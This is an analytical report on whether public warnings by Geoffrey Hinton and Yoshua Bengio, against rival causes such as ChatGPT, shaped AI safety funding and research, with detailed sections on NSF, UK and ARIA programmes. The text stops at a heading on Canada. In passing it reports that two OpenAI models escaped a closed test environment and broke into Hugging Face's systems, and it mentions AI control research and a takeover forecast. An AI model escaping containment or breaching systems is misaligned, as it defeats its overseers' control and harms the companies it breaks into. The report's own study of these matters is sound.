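# Did endorsements by senior scientists change AI safety funding, hiring, venues and citations?

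## The endorsements, the rival causes and how to tell them apart

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. One part, alignment, tries to make systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Other parts test models for dangerous abilities or study what goes on inside them. Until a few years ago the field was small and funded largely by a few philanthropists. Since 2023 its funding, jobs, conference papers and citations have grown.

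In that same year some of the most eminent computer scientists began to warn publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The two best known are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. Their warnings may have brought in some of the money and people. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months before, and a chatbot used by millions might have brought in the same money and people without the warnings.

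An endorsement is a public statement by an eminent scientist that AI risk is serious or that safety research deserves support. Participation is work that such a scientist does for the field, such as founding an institute, directing a programme or supervising students. The two need separate accounts because a scientist's work can do a great deal for a field even if their opinion persuades nobody.

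### The endorsements

The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's page, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, but the press reported the letter a week later. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Bengio's institute, Mila, says in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he signed that day. 29 March is the better date from which to measure effects, since few funders or students can have reacted to the letter before the newspapers had it. The signatories also called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research".

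Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

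Business leaders signed too, which makes the scientists' influence harder to isolate. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, but it opened with the industry leaders and named Hinton and Bengio further down. Kahn's report on the pause letter likewise opened with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A minister who changed a budget after reading either article may have been reacting to the business leaders rather than the scientists.

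On 8 October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Press release*, 2024). The prize raised Hinton's standing when he was already endorsing safety research, but it was not itself an endorsement of that research.

The statements of 2025 and 2026 are more numerous and more political. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, researchers and former politicians called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* puts their number at 200. A month later, another statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of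 Life Institute lists this statement under 22 September 2025, but The Jakarta Post (2025) reported it on 22 October, and again the later date is the useful one. Hinton and Bengio both signed, as had some 50,000 other people by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about it in its newsletter. The institute's count has since passed 134,000, so it is as much a petition as a statement by scientists.

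More than 400 scientists then published a letter on 13 October 2026 asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models during tests and to keep a record of failures. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that nearly 70 of them were Canadian, including Hinton and Bengio, and that the signatories also wanted more emphasis on safety research. Both men have continued to speak publicly about AI risks, Hinton in Toronto on 11 November and Bengio later that month in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

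Other prominent figures in AI have challenged their authority. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's predictions in September 2026, and Hinton replied in an interview reported in Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). LeCun did not sign the October letter. According to the Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), he regarded the incidents behind it as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat to humanity. Hinton and LeCun are both Turing laureates, so a hiring committee or a minister could find a laureate on either side of the debate.

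### The rival causes

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and, according to Global News, reached 100 million monthly users in two months. GPT-4 followed in mid-March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter became public. These releases could have had any of the effects that an endorsement could. They gave ministers a reason to ask about AI, students a reason to study it, and researchers something new to test.

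Advances in AI also produced the endorsements. Bengio sets out the sequence in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, but within a month or two he grew more and more impressed by its performance. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. His estimate of when AI would reach human level moved from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and he signed the pause letter. He gave WNYC Studios the same reason. Hinton's account is shorter but similar. He had thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more, and the progress of the previous five years changed his mind.

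One detail in Bengio's account counts against the power of endorsement. In 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a book on the danger of losing control of AI by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on the subject. He understood the argument and thought it good that some people worked on safety, but he continued his own research as before. Russell's warning raised his awareness, but it took a working chatbot to change what he did. This is one man's recollection, and he suggests that people who have built a career on AI find such warnings painful to accept, so students with no career to defend may respond more readily.

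By contrast, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund reduced philanthropic funding for AI safety just before the endorsements began. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its charitable fund, which had started giving to AI safety projects earlier that year, stopped giving. Growth measured from that low point will look larger than growth measured from the level before the collapse.

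The release of open-weight models is a less obvious rival cause. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Outside academics can only type questions into a closed model like GPT-4 and read the answers. With the weights, they can look inside a model, retrain it or build attacks against it on a university's own computers. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023 and released Llama 2 more widely that July. This access made many safety papers feasible, regardless of Hinton's endorsement.

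By 2025 and 2026, AI was progressing faster and some of its failures had become public. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of AI companies published their own letter about the pace of development soon afterwards. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed a statement by economists in favour of stronger regulation, a proposal from Hassabis for a standards body, and an appeal by Nvidia and others against any ban on open models, all from the same month as the letter.

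| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy; its Future Fund stops | Rival cause (less money) |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Rival cause |
| February 2023 | Meta gives researchers access to LLaMA's weights | Rival cause |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Rival cause |
| 29 March 2023 | Pause letter reaches the press | Endorsement |
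| 1 May 2023 | Hinton announces that he has left Google | Endorsement |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Endorsement, with company chiefs |
| 8 October 2024 | Hinton wins the Nobel Prize | Prestige only |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines | Endorsement |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Endorsement and mass petition |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | Rival cause |
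| 13 October 2026 | Letter of 400 scientists on containment | Endorsement |

### Three routes, and participation

An endorsement could work by making the topic respectable. Conference reviewers and hiring committees may avoid a subject that their colleagues find embarrassing. Bengio discussed such taboos among AI researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023). If the most cited computer scientists treat loss of control as a serious problem, a young researcher risks less by writing about it. Researchers have measured effects of this kind in other sciences. In AI safety, they should appear in accepted papers, citations and faculty posts after a year or more.

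The attention of funders and ministers is a faster route. In a documentary, Hinton describes a duty to use the reputation that has made him a spokesman, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, which cites The Guardian. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, forecast that an AI takeover was possible within 18 months. Hinton heard this at the lectures he organises in Toronto and said that he would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) places him on the programme of the European Union leaders' meeting in Dublin, as one of two outside guests in the opening session. The invitation gave Hinton a chance to present Christiano's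 forecast to the leaders, but such a meeting does not necessarily lead to safety funding. The leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and attention to AI can lead to spending on data centres instead.

Recruitment is the slowest of the three routes. A student who heard Hinton in May 2023 would typically apply for a doctorate that winter, start in autumn 2024 and publish a first paper in 2025 or later. Effects on short training programmes appear sooner. Applications are the best measure of this route, because the number of places depends on money and supervisors as well as interest.

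Senior scientists can also raise funding, hiring and paper counts by taking part in AI safety work themselves. In November 2023 Bengio took on the first "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, a commission that Obsolete likened to an early version of the UN's climate panel. He has since launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop safe AI systems and that appears in Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*. If LawZero hires ten researchers, the number of safety jobs rises by ten, and their publications add to the number of safety papers, even if no endorsement influenced anyone else. Some activities are both participation and endorsement. Hinton organises his lecture series, for example, and it also serves as a platform for endorsement. Telling the two causes apart therefore requires tracing how a particular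 grant, post or paper came about.

### Five tests

1. *Timing.* Did the change come after the endorsement? Example: the British government announced its AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, after the pause letter but a week before Hinton's departure, so his departure cannot have caused it. Timing can only rule an endorsement out. The relevant date is also that of the decision, which may lie months before the announcement.

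2. *Trend.* Does the change exceed the prior trend, the growth that the measure already showed before spring 2023? Excess growth is the actual value divided by the value that the prior trend would have given. Example, with invented numbers: a topic has 50 papers in 2021, 100 in 2022 and 300 in 2023. If it was doubling every year, the trend gives 200 for 2023 and excess growth is 1.5; if it was adding 50 papers a year, the trend gives 150 and excess growth is 2. The choice of curve matters a good deal when there are only a few earlier years to fit.

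3. *Comparison.* Did a similar set of papers, funders or countries, which the endorsements reached less, change less? Example: if papers on loss of control triple while papers on bias in the same chatbots also triple, the endorsements have no extra growth to explain. Meta, whose leaders stayed off the 2023 statement, looks like a ready-made comparison for the other companies. It is a poor one, because LeCun was its chief AI scientist at the time and the company's views differed before anybody signed anything.

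4. *Reasons.* What did the people who made the decision give as their reason? Example: Bengio's own explanation for signing in 2023 points to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which counts for the chatbots. Funders have published reasons for some of their grants as well. Reasons written down before or at the time of a decision are worth more than memories, and a famous name in a press release may be there for decoration.

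5. *Withdrawal.* Did the measure fall where endorsement continued but another cause was withdrawn? Example: if a government closes a grant programme and its former grantees publish fewer safety papers, while Hinton and Bengio go on signing letters, then the money was holding the number up. FTX cannot serve here, since its fund collapsed before the endorsements started. Nor can anyone run the test in reverse: neither man has stopped warning since 2023, so there is no period in which endorsement ceased and everything else carried on.

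### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

From ChatGPT's release to the one-sentence statement is six months to the day. Within those months fall both OpenAI releases, LLaMA, the British taskforce, the pause letter and Hinton's departure, and also Altman's testimony in mid-May, in which he warned of "interactive disinformation", as Fortune (2023) reported. Most measures of a research field are yearly. A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that the number of safety papers in a year, y, follows

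y = a + b·t + e·E + c·C

Here t is the year, a is the starting level and b·t is the prior trend. E is 0 before the endorsements and 1 afterwards, and C is 0 before capable chatbots and 1 afterwards. The unknowns e and c are the number of papers that each cause adds. In yearly data, E and C are identical, because both are 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023, so we can estimate only the sum e + c. If there are 100 papers above trend, the endorsements may account for all of them or for none. Adding later years does not help, because E and C both stay at 1.

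When a rival event falls within six months of an endorsement, the rise in a measure is at most an upper limit on the endorsement's effect, and only if the rival event also raised the measure. The rise in philanthropic funding is not even an upper limit, because the loss of FTX reduced funding and could hide part of a real effect. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison chosen. Without ChatGPT, Bengio would probably not have signed in 2023, so the sensible comparison is with a world that had the chatbots but in which he and Hinton kept quiet. Comparison groups and stated reasons approximate that comparison better than any graph of totals.

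The effects of the later endorsements are also hard to separate from other causes. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed the October 2026 letter, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that the signatories were worried about models breaking containment during tests. The Hugging Face breach had happened three months earlier. Any safety funding that follows in 2027 will come after both the letter and the breach, so either could have prompted it. The Nobel Prize is the easiest to separate by date, because it raised Hinton's standing without a new incident or a new letter. But companies were releasing stronger models every few months around that time, and the prize also promoted machine learning as a whole.

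## The US National Science Foundation's safety programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computing research in the United States. On 27 February 2023 it invited proposals for a new grant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, on how to make systems that contain machine learning safe. The pause letter reached the press a month later, so that year's endorsements cannot have prompted the programme. They could still have changed who applied and what happened to federal support afterwards.

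### What NSF asked for

NSF planned to spend $20 million through its call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Small grants could reach $800,000 over three years and large ones $1.5 million over four. NSF would make up to five small and four large grants at each deadline, which at the maximum sizes comes to $10 million a year.

Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system and what assumptions about its surroundings that safety depended on. They also had to propose a way to check this, by mathematical proof or rigorous testing, and the tests for a large grant had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and work that makes a system safer only by raising its score on standard accuracy tests.

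This definition only partly overlaps with what most safety researchers at AI companies and non-profits do. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the alignment problem, among the behaviours to prevent, and it welcomed methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. But a project on keeping a power grid stable in a storm also qualified.

Part of the money came from private funders. Open Philanthropy, whose areas of risk include advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass it on to researchers. If that sum was part of the $20 million, it made up a quarter. The call also named Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, as a partner. NSF alone made the funding decisions. The two partners could observe the review process and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but their employees could not take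 part in any proposal.

### Was it planned before ChatGPT?

Talks about the National Science Foundation (NSF) programme probably began in about early 2022, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The only direct evidence is one sentence in *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, which described NSF's call for proposals as the outcome of "a year of negotiation". The call does not say when the talks began. The post also thanked Open Philanthropy for its "essential" support.

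ChatGPT may well have changed how NSF presented the programme without having caused it. The call appeared 89 days after ChatGPT's public release. If ChatGPT had prompted the programme, NSF would have had to find two outside partners, agree terms with them and get three of its own divisions to back one text in that time. The call takes its examples from medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines, and does not mention chatbots. NSF first described the programme as covering "autonomous and generative AI technologies" in the award announcement, eight months after the call.

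People gave mixed reasons for the programme, mostly afterwards. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of grantees in Philadelphia, identifies the safety of autonomous systems in control and robotics as the catalyst. Michael Littman, who headed one of the three NSF divisions, told Federal News Network that the aim was to apply to software the safety principles that engineers use for bridges and aeroplanes. He also said that NSF was trying to "respond to the moment" now that ChatGPT had caught the public's imagination, but he was talking about its AI work in general.

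Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, introduced a University of Pennsylvania project with the release of ChatGPT and the rival products that followed, although the philanthropic plan behind the programme was older than these chatbots. The researchers planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise over unpredictable terrain. Mallon did not cite a warning from Hinton or Bengio, and neither did Littman in that interview. The best explanation for the programme is therefore the philanthropic plan, which also predated the endorsements, combined with NSF engineers' existing interest in safe machines.

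### The two deadlines

NSF took proposals in two rounds under the same rules. The first deadline was 26 May 2023, four days before the one-sentence statement on extinction, and the second was 16 January 2024, more than seven months after it. If the statement made safety respectable among computer scientists, one would expect the second round to attract more proposals or new kinds of researcher.

| | First round | Second round |
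|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 26 May 2023 | 16 January 2024 |
| Days since NSF posted the call | 88 | 323 |
| Endorsements by then | Pause letter, Hinton's departure | The same, and the extinction statement |
| Planned awards | About 9 | About 9 |
| Planned sum | $10 million | $10 million |
| Awards made | 11 | No total on NSF's programme page |
| Sum awarded | $10.9 million | No total on NSF's programme page |
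| Proposals received | No published count | No published count |

The last row matters most, because without the number of proposals nobody outside NSF can tell whether interest rose. NSF does not give that number in the call, the announcement of the first awards or its programme page, and Littman told Federal News Network only that some of the proposals received looked "really fantastic".

Even with proposal counts, comparing the two deadlines would give only a rough measure of the endorsements' effect. The first deadline came 58 days after the pause letter reached the press and 25 days after Hinton announced his departure, so it is not a clean baseline. Applicants were also still learning about the programme around the time of the letter. The Computing Community Consortium advertised an NSF webinar about it for 5 April, a week after the letter. The second group of applicants had almost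 four times as long to prepare and could look at the winners of the first round. These differences alone would probably increase the number of proposals. Isolating the endorsements' effect would require comparing the increase with those for other NSF computing calls with deadlines on similar dates.

Proposals are a better measure of interest than awards, because NSF had fixed the budget in advance. In the first round it made two more awards than planned and spent $0.9 million (9%) more. The endorsements therefore increased the round's size by at most $0.9 million, and they may have added nothing, since an agency can exceed its estimate just because the good proposals happened to cost more in total.

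NSF announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. A repost of the release from NSF (2023) bears that date, and the Benton Institute's *NSF invests $10.9 Million in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* (2023) listed it in a digest the next day. The announcement also appears in NSF's *A Fond Farewell*, a newsletter in which the head of its computing directorate looked ahead to leaving in December 2023. One trade report, Cooper's *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (2024), is dated 28 June 2024, which would place the awards after the second deadline. However, Cooper wrote that NSF had spoken on "Tuesday", and 31 October 2023 was a Tuesday.

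NSF had made at least some of the decisions even earlier. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists a share of $750,000 in one project from 1 October 2023. The first round therefore went from call to award within eight months, and an endorsement could have influenced it only before October.

### Who received the money

Nine of the eleven projects deal with physical machines or with general methods for learning safely. Researchers at Princeton are building a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something dangerous. A group at the University of Virginia generates rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and uses them to make the software more robust. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are working on power systems, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison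 are working on detecting data unlike anything in a model's training data.

The other two projects concern generative AI directly and are the closest to the dangers that Hinton and Bengio describe. Researchers at Harvard are looking for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, in the near and long term. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois are developing ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences. One aim is to align these systems with human values.

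Most of the grantees had come from control theory (the mathematics of steering machines), formal methods (techniques for proving that software meets a specification) or research on computers that run physical equipment. The workshop's organisers invited specialists in language models and learning theory to add other perspectives. So the programme mostly paid established engineers for work close to what they already did, and they would probably have joined without a warning about superhuman chatbots.

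The one second-round award with public details at hand looks similar. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a Georgia Tech project that began in October 2024 and draws on control theory and formal methods. Its abstract repeats several of the call's phrases almost word for word, including the claim that testing on a fixed set of data gives "only limited assurance". One award is too few to characterise the whole round, but the borrowed wording shows that a funder can change how researchers describe their work without changing their convictions. This matters for every later count of safety papers that relies on keywords.

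In FedScoop's *Director of NSF’s AI division discusses the tech’s limits and opportunities*, Littman said he was very sceptical that language models could solve problems people had not already discussed. He also said NSF had taken care not to "just swing the spotlight at language models".

The programme was large compared with one estimate of global AI safety spending, but small compared with NSF's AI budget. A commenter under the *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* post cited an estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on AI safety in 2020. By that estimate, NSF was adding roughly a year's worth of the field's funding, but the figure surely left out most research on safe robots, which received much of NSF's money. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reported that the agency funded more than $800 million of AI-related activity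 in fiscal 2023, and the programme's $10.9 million is about 1.4% of that. NSF's AI budget was already large before the endorsements. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows $702 million for fiscal 2021 and a request of $734 million for 2023.

### Federal support after January 2025

NSF has since archived the programme, which ended on schedule. The call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and its last deadline passed a year before Donald Trump returned to office. NSF did not renew the programme under that name, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page gives no reason.

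Federal policy on AI safety changed in January 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. A month later, Littman said that work NSF had spent "basically two years" following up was "more or less taken off the table" (Baek, 2025, in *Man + Machine*). A hiring freeze prevented the agency from replacing him when his term ended that summer. NSF also cancelled hundreds of existing grants that did not match the new administration's priorities. Alder reported for FedScoop that the affected subjects included diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, while AI research and infrastructure remained a priority.

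The US AI Safety Institute went through a similar change. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test advanced models. The spring endorsements could have contributed to its creation, but so could ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the company chiefs' signatures on the extinction statement, which also came before it. We can't tell from the dates how much each contributed. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name but keeping a government body for evaluating AI. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, describes the center's remit as voluntary standards and the coordination of AI evaluation across the federal government.

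Griffin's main subject is a plan that NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced on 1 June 2026. AI Forge is to be a forum through which universities receive grants of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, with the renamed institute as third partner. It has three research areas:

- interpretability, which is the attempt to understand why a model behaves as it does
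- AI control, which aims at verifiable evidence that a model's behaviour stays within bounds and under human oversight
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack

The third was outside the scope of the 2023 programme. Griffin links the second to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of AI systems acting against their developers. AI Forge's subject matter is therefore closer to the field's own agenda than that of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was, although the agencies justify AI Forge on national security grounds.

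The size of AI Forge is unknown because, according to Griffin, the agencies have not disclosed a budget. Griffin, who writes for a company that sells grant-writing software, guesses that there will be 20 to 60 active projects, which at the stated grant sizes would total between $15 million and $180 million a year. Without a budget or a list of awards, AI Forge is still a plan and does not yet count as growth in funding. Neither the July disclosure of the Hugging Face breach nor the scientists' October letter could have prompted the programme, because it was announced before both.

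Hinton and Bengio kept issuing warnings throughout these changes. Hinton had won his Nobel Prize a little over three months before Trump revoked the order, and the statements on red lines and superintelligence followed in 2025. Federal policy still changed with the presidency, which is good evidence that endorsements by eminent scientists were not enough to preserve it, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect. The new administration could have closed the institute outright, and nobody knows whether it would have done so if the scientists had kept quiet.

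It is also too early for the withdrawal test to settle the question. The grants in Arizona and Georgia both run until September 2027, and papers usually appear some time after the work is done, so a drop in the grantees' output is unlikely to be visible before 2028.

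## British and Canadian public money

Britain's spending, like NSF's programme, originated before the endorsements of spring 2023. That March the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, which now funds university research. Canada began a year later and with less money, although Hinton and Bengio both live there. Its largest commitment so far, made jointly with Germany in September 2026, is to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero.

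### A taskforce for growth

According to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in the government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update of defence and foreign policy. *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI, gives the update's publication date as 13 March, a day before OpenAI released GPT-4 and 16 days before the pause letter reached the press. British spending is usually dated from 24 April, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised the taskforce £100 million. The letter could have affected the sum or the wording in April, but not the decision to have a taskforce.

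Ministers gave mostly economic reasons in April. They wanted "sovereign" capabilities so that British public services would not depend entirely on foreign companies, and they cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth. The taskforce was to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying systems for public services, with the first pilots to start within six months. Two days after the March review, the government had also set aside about £900 million in the Budget for computing, including a new supercomputer.

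The announcement presented safety mainly as a condition of adoption, because businesses and the public would not use systems they did not trust. Donelan did promise that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, and the UK Government linked this to its March white paper on AI regulation. The announcement mentions ChatGPT and Google's Bard but not Hinton, Bengio or the pause letter.

Business had been asking for much the same thing. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the government's advisory AI Council, told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own language models. Tech Monitor cited his evidence, given the month before, in its report on the new taskforce. Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, advised Sunak and Donelan on the taskforce.

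Under the April plan, much of the £100 million would not have counted as safety funding by any definition safety researchers use, since a hospital buying a chatbot, for example, is not doing safety research. The money became safety funding because ministers changed the taskforce's purpose over the following summer.

### The turn towards extreme risks

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the one-sentence statement on extinction was published, Sunak announced that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety. It took place that November at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions, in a short paragraph near the top, the warning that "dozens of leading experts" had given the week before. This is the most direct evidence that an endorsement influenced British policy, because officials wrote it at the time and put the warning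 ahead of the diplomatic background.

But the same announcement also lists other influences. Sunak had discussed AI with the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, at Hiroshima in May. That month he had also met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all later signed the statement, in Downing Street. The government's summary of the Downing Street meeting, on 24 May, already listed existential threats among the risks discussed. So extreme risk was on the prime minister's agenda six days before the statement appeared, and company heads were among those who raised it with him. Hinton's departure from Google and the pause letter came earlier still and may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the government did not say so in anything it published.

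Eight days is also very little time to conceive of an international summit and coordinate its announcement with a White House visit. Officials had probably begun planning such a meeting before the statement came out, and could have added a reference to the statement in an afternoon.

Later in June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. By the time the UK Government published *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce's work included research on the risks of AI, and Sunak was speaking of what the country owed to its children and grandchildren. In April, Hogarth had published an essay calling for a slower race towards what he called God-like AI. He is not an eminent scientist, so the essay does not count as an endorsement here, but it shows that the man in charge of the £100 million had reached his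 own view before Hinton spoke.

On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and Bengio joined its advisory board. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Logic reports that eight major developers agreed at the summit to let the institute check their models before release, and that it later had difficulty getting access to the models.

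Britain would very likely have had a £100 million taskforce even if no scientist had warned about extinction, but the taskforce would have spent more on computers and on software for public services. The May 2023 warnings from scientists and company heads are a plausible reason why it turned to testing models for dangerous abilities instead. If so, the warnings changed how up to £100 million was used but added little or nothing to total spending, so budget totals would not show their effect. We can't separate the scientists' influence from the company heads', because ministers heard from both in the same few weeks and mentioned both in the same press release.

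### The institute's grants

The AI Safety Institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, had little to do with extinction. Ministers announced the £8.5 million scheme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It opened on 15 October, a week after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, but the prize cannot have prompted the funding because ministers had promised it five months earlier. The first phase offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each.

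According to the UK Government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the grants were for research on deepfakes, misinformation, cyber-attacks and unexpected failures of AI, for example in the financial sector. A new government had taken office by then. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he was focused on speeding up AI adoption and that the grants would help by increasing people's trust in the technology. The institute chose 20 projects, according to the *Grants* page of its successor, the UK AI Security Institute.

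That successor is the same organisation, renamed with "security" in place of "safety". In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI misuse and protecting critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund at £5 million and quotes the minister Feryal Clark, who said the reasons for investing in AI were economic growth, jobs and better public services, and that security was a precondition. Her argument resembles the one ministers made in April 2023.

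The UK AI Security Institute started paying outside researchers on a large scale for work on the danger that Hinton and Bengio describe only when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. This fund supports research into methods that keep AI systems under human control when they are more capable than today's. It had over £15 million at the start and £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million includes money from other funders, so it overstates what the British taxpayer contributed.

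| | Backers at the launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies, and CIFAR, a research charity that runs Canada's national AI strategy | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

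Only two of the contributions have published figures. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, which is a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that the fund gained after its launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says the money pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved, and that the company had no say in which ones. Canada's share was C$1 million, or roughly £550,000, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

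More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. It is hard to say what drew the applicants, because there was no earlier round to compare with. Grants of up to £1 million, some with free computing, would have attracted researchers whatever Bengio had said in 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute recruited seven expert advisers to guide the fund's research focus, including Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing laureate; Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; and Bengio. Their prestige may have helped the fund attract a few more applicants. Mathematicians and economists could see from the list that alignment had become an acceptable subject for serious academics. The institute has not published a survey of applicants that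 could test whether the names mattered to them.

LawZero was one of the 60 grantees. The institute says that the advisers guide the fund's direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board judge the proposals. It does not explain how it handled an application from an adviser's own organisation.

In February 2026 the institute expected to open a second round that summer. By August it had closed applications and considered a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, although it planned other academic grants, according to its page for *The Alignment Project*. It gave no reason. Continued warnings from Bengio and Hinton did not keep the second round on schedule, and neither did the Hugging Face breach, which had just given the subject more publicity than any letter had.

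### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The British programme most closely linked to Bengio is ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million over four years. It aims to put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the equipment the system controls, such as a power grid. The gatekeeper contains a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen to it. It allows an action only if there is a computer-checkable proof that the probability of harm stays below a set limit.

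David Dalrymple, the programme's director, published this plan and invited the first proposals in the first half of 2024. Bengio joined as scientific director that August, so his arrival cannot explain the budget, though it may explain some later developments, such as who applied for the later grants. ARIA exists to fund ideas that other funders think too speculative, so the plan suited it regardless of Bengio's endorsement the year before, but that endorsement may have made the agency readier to fund it.

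### Canada's institute

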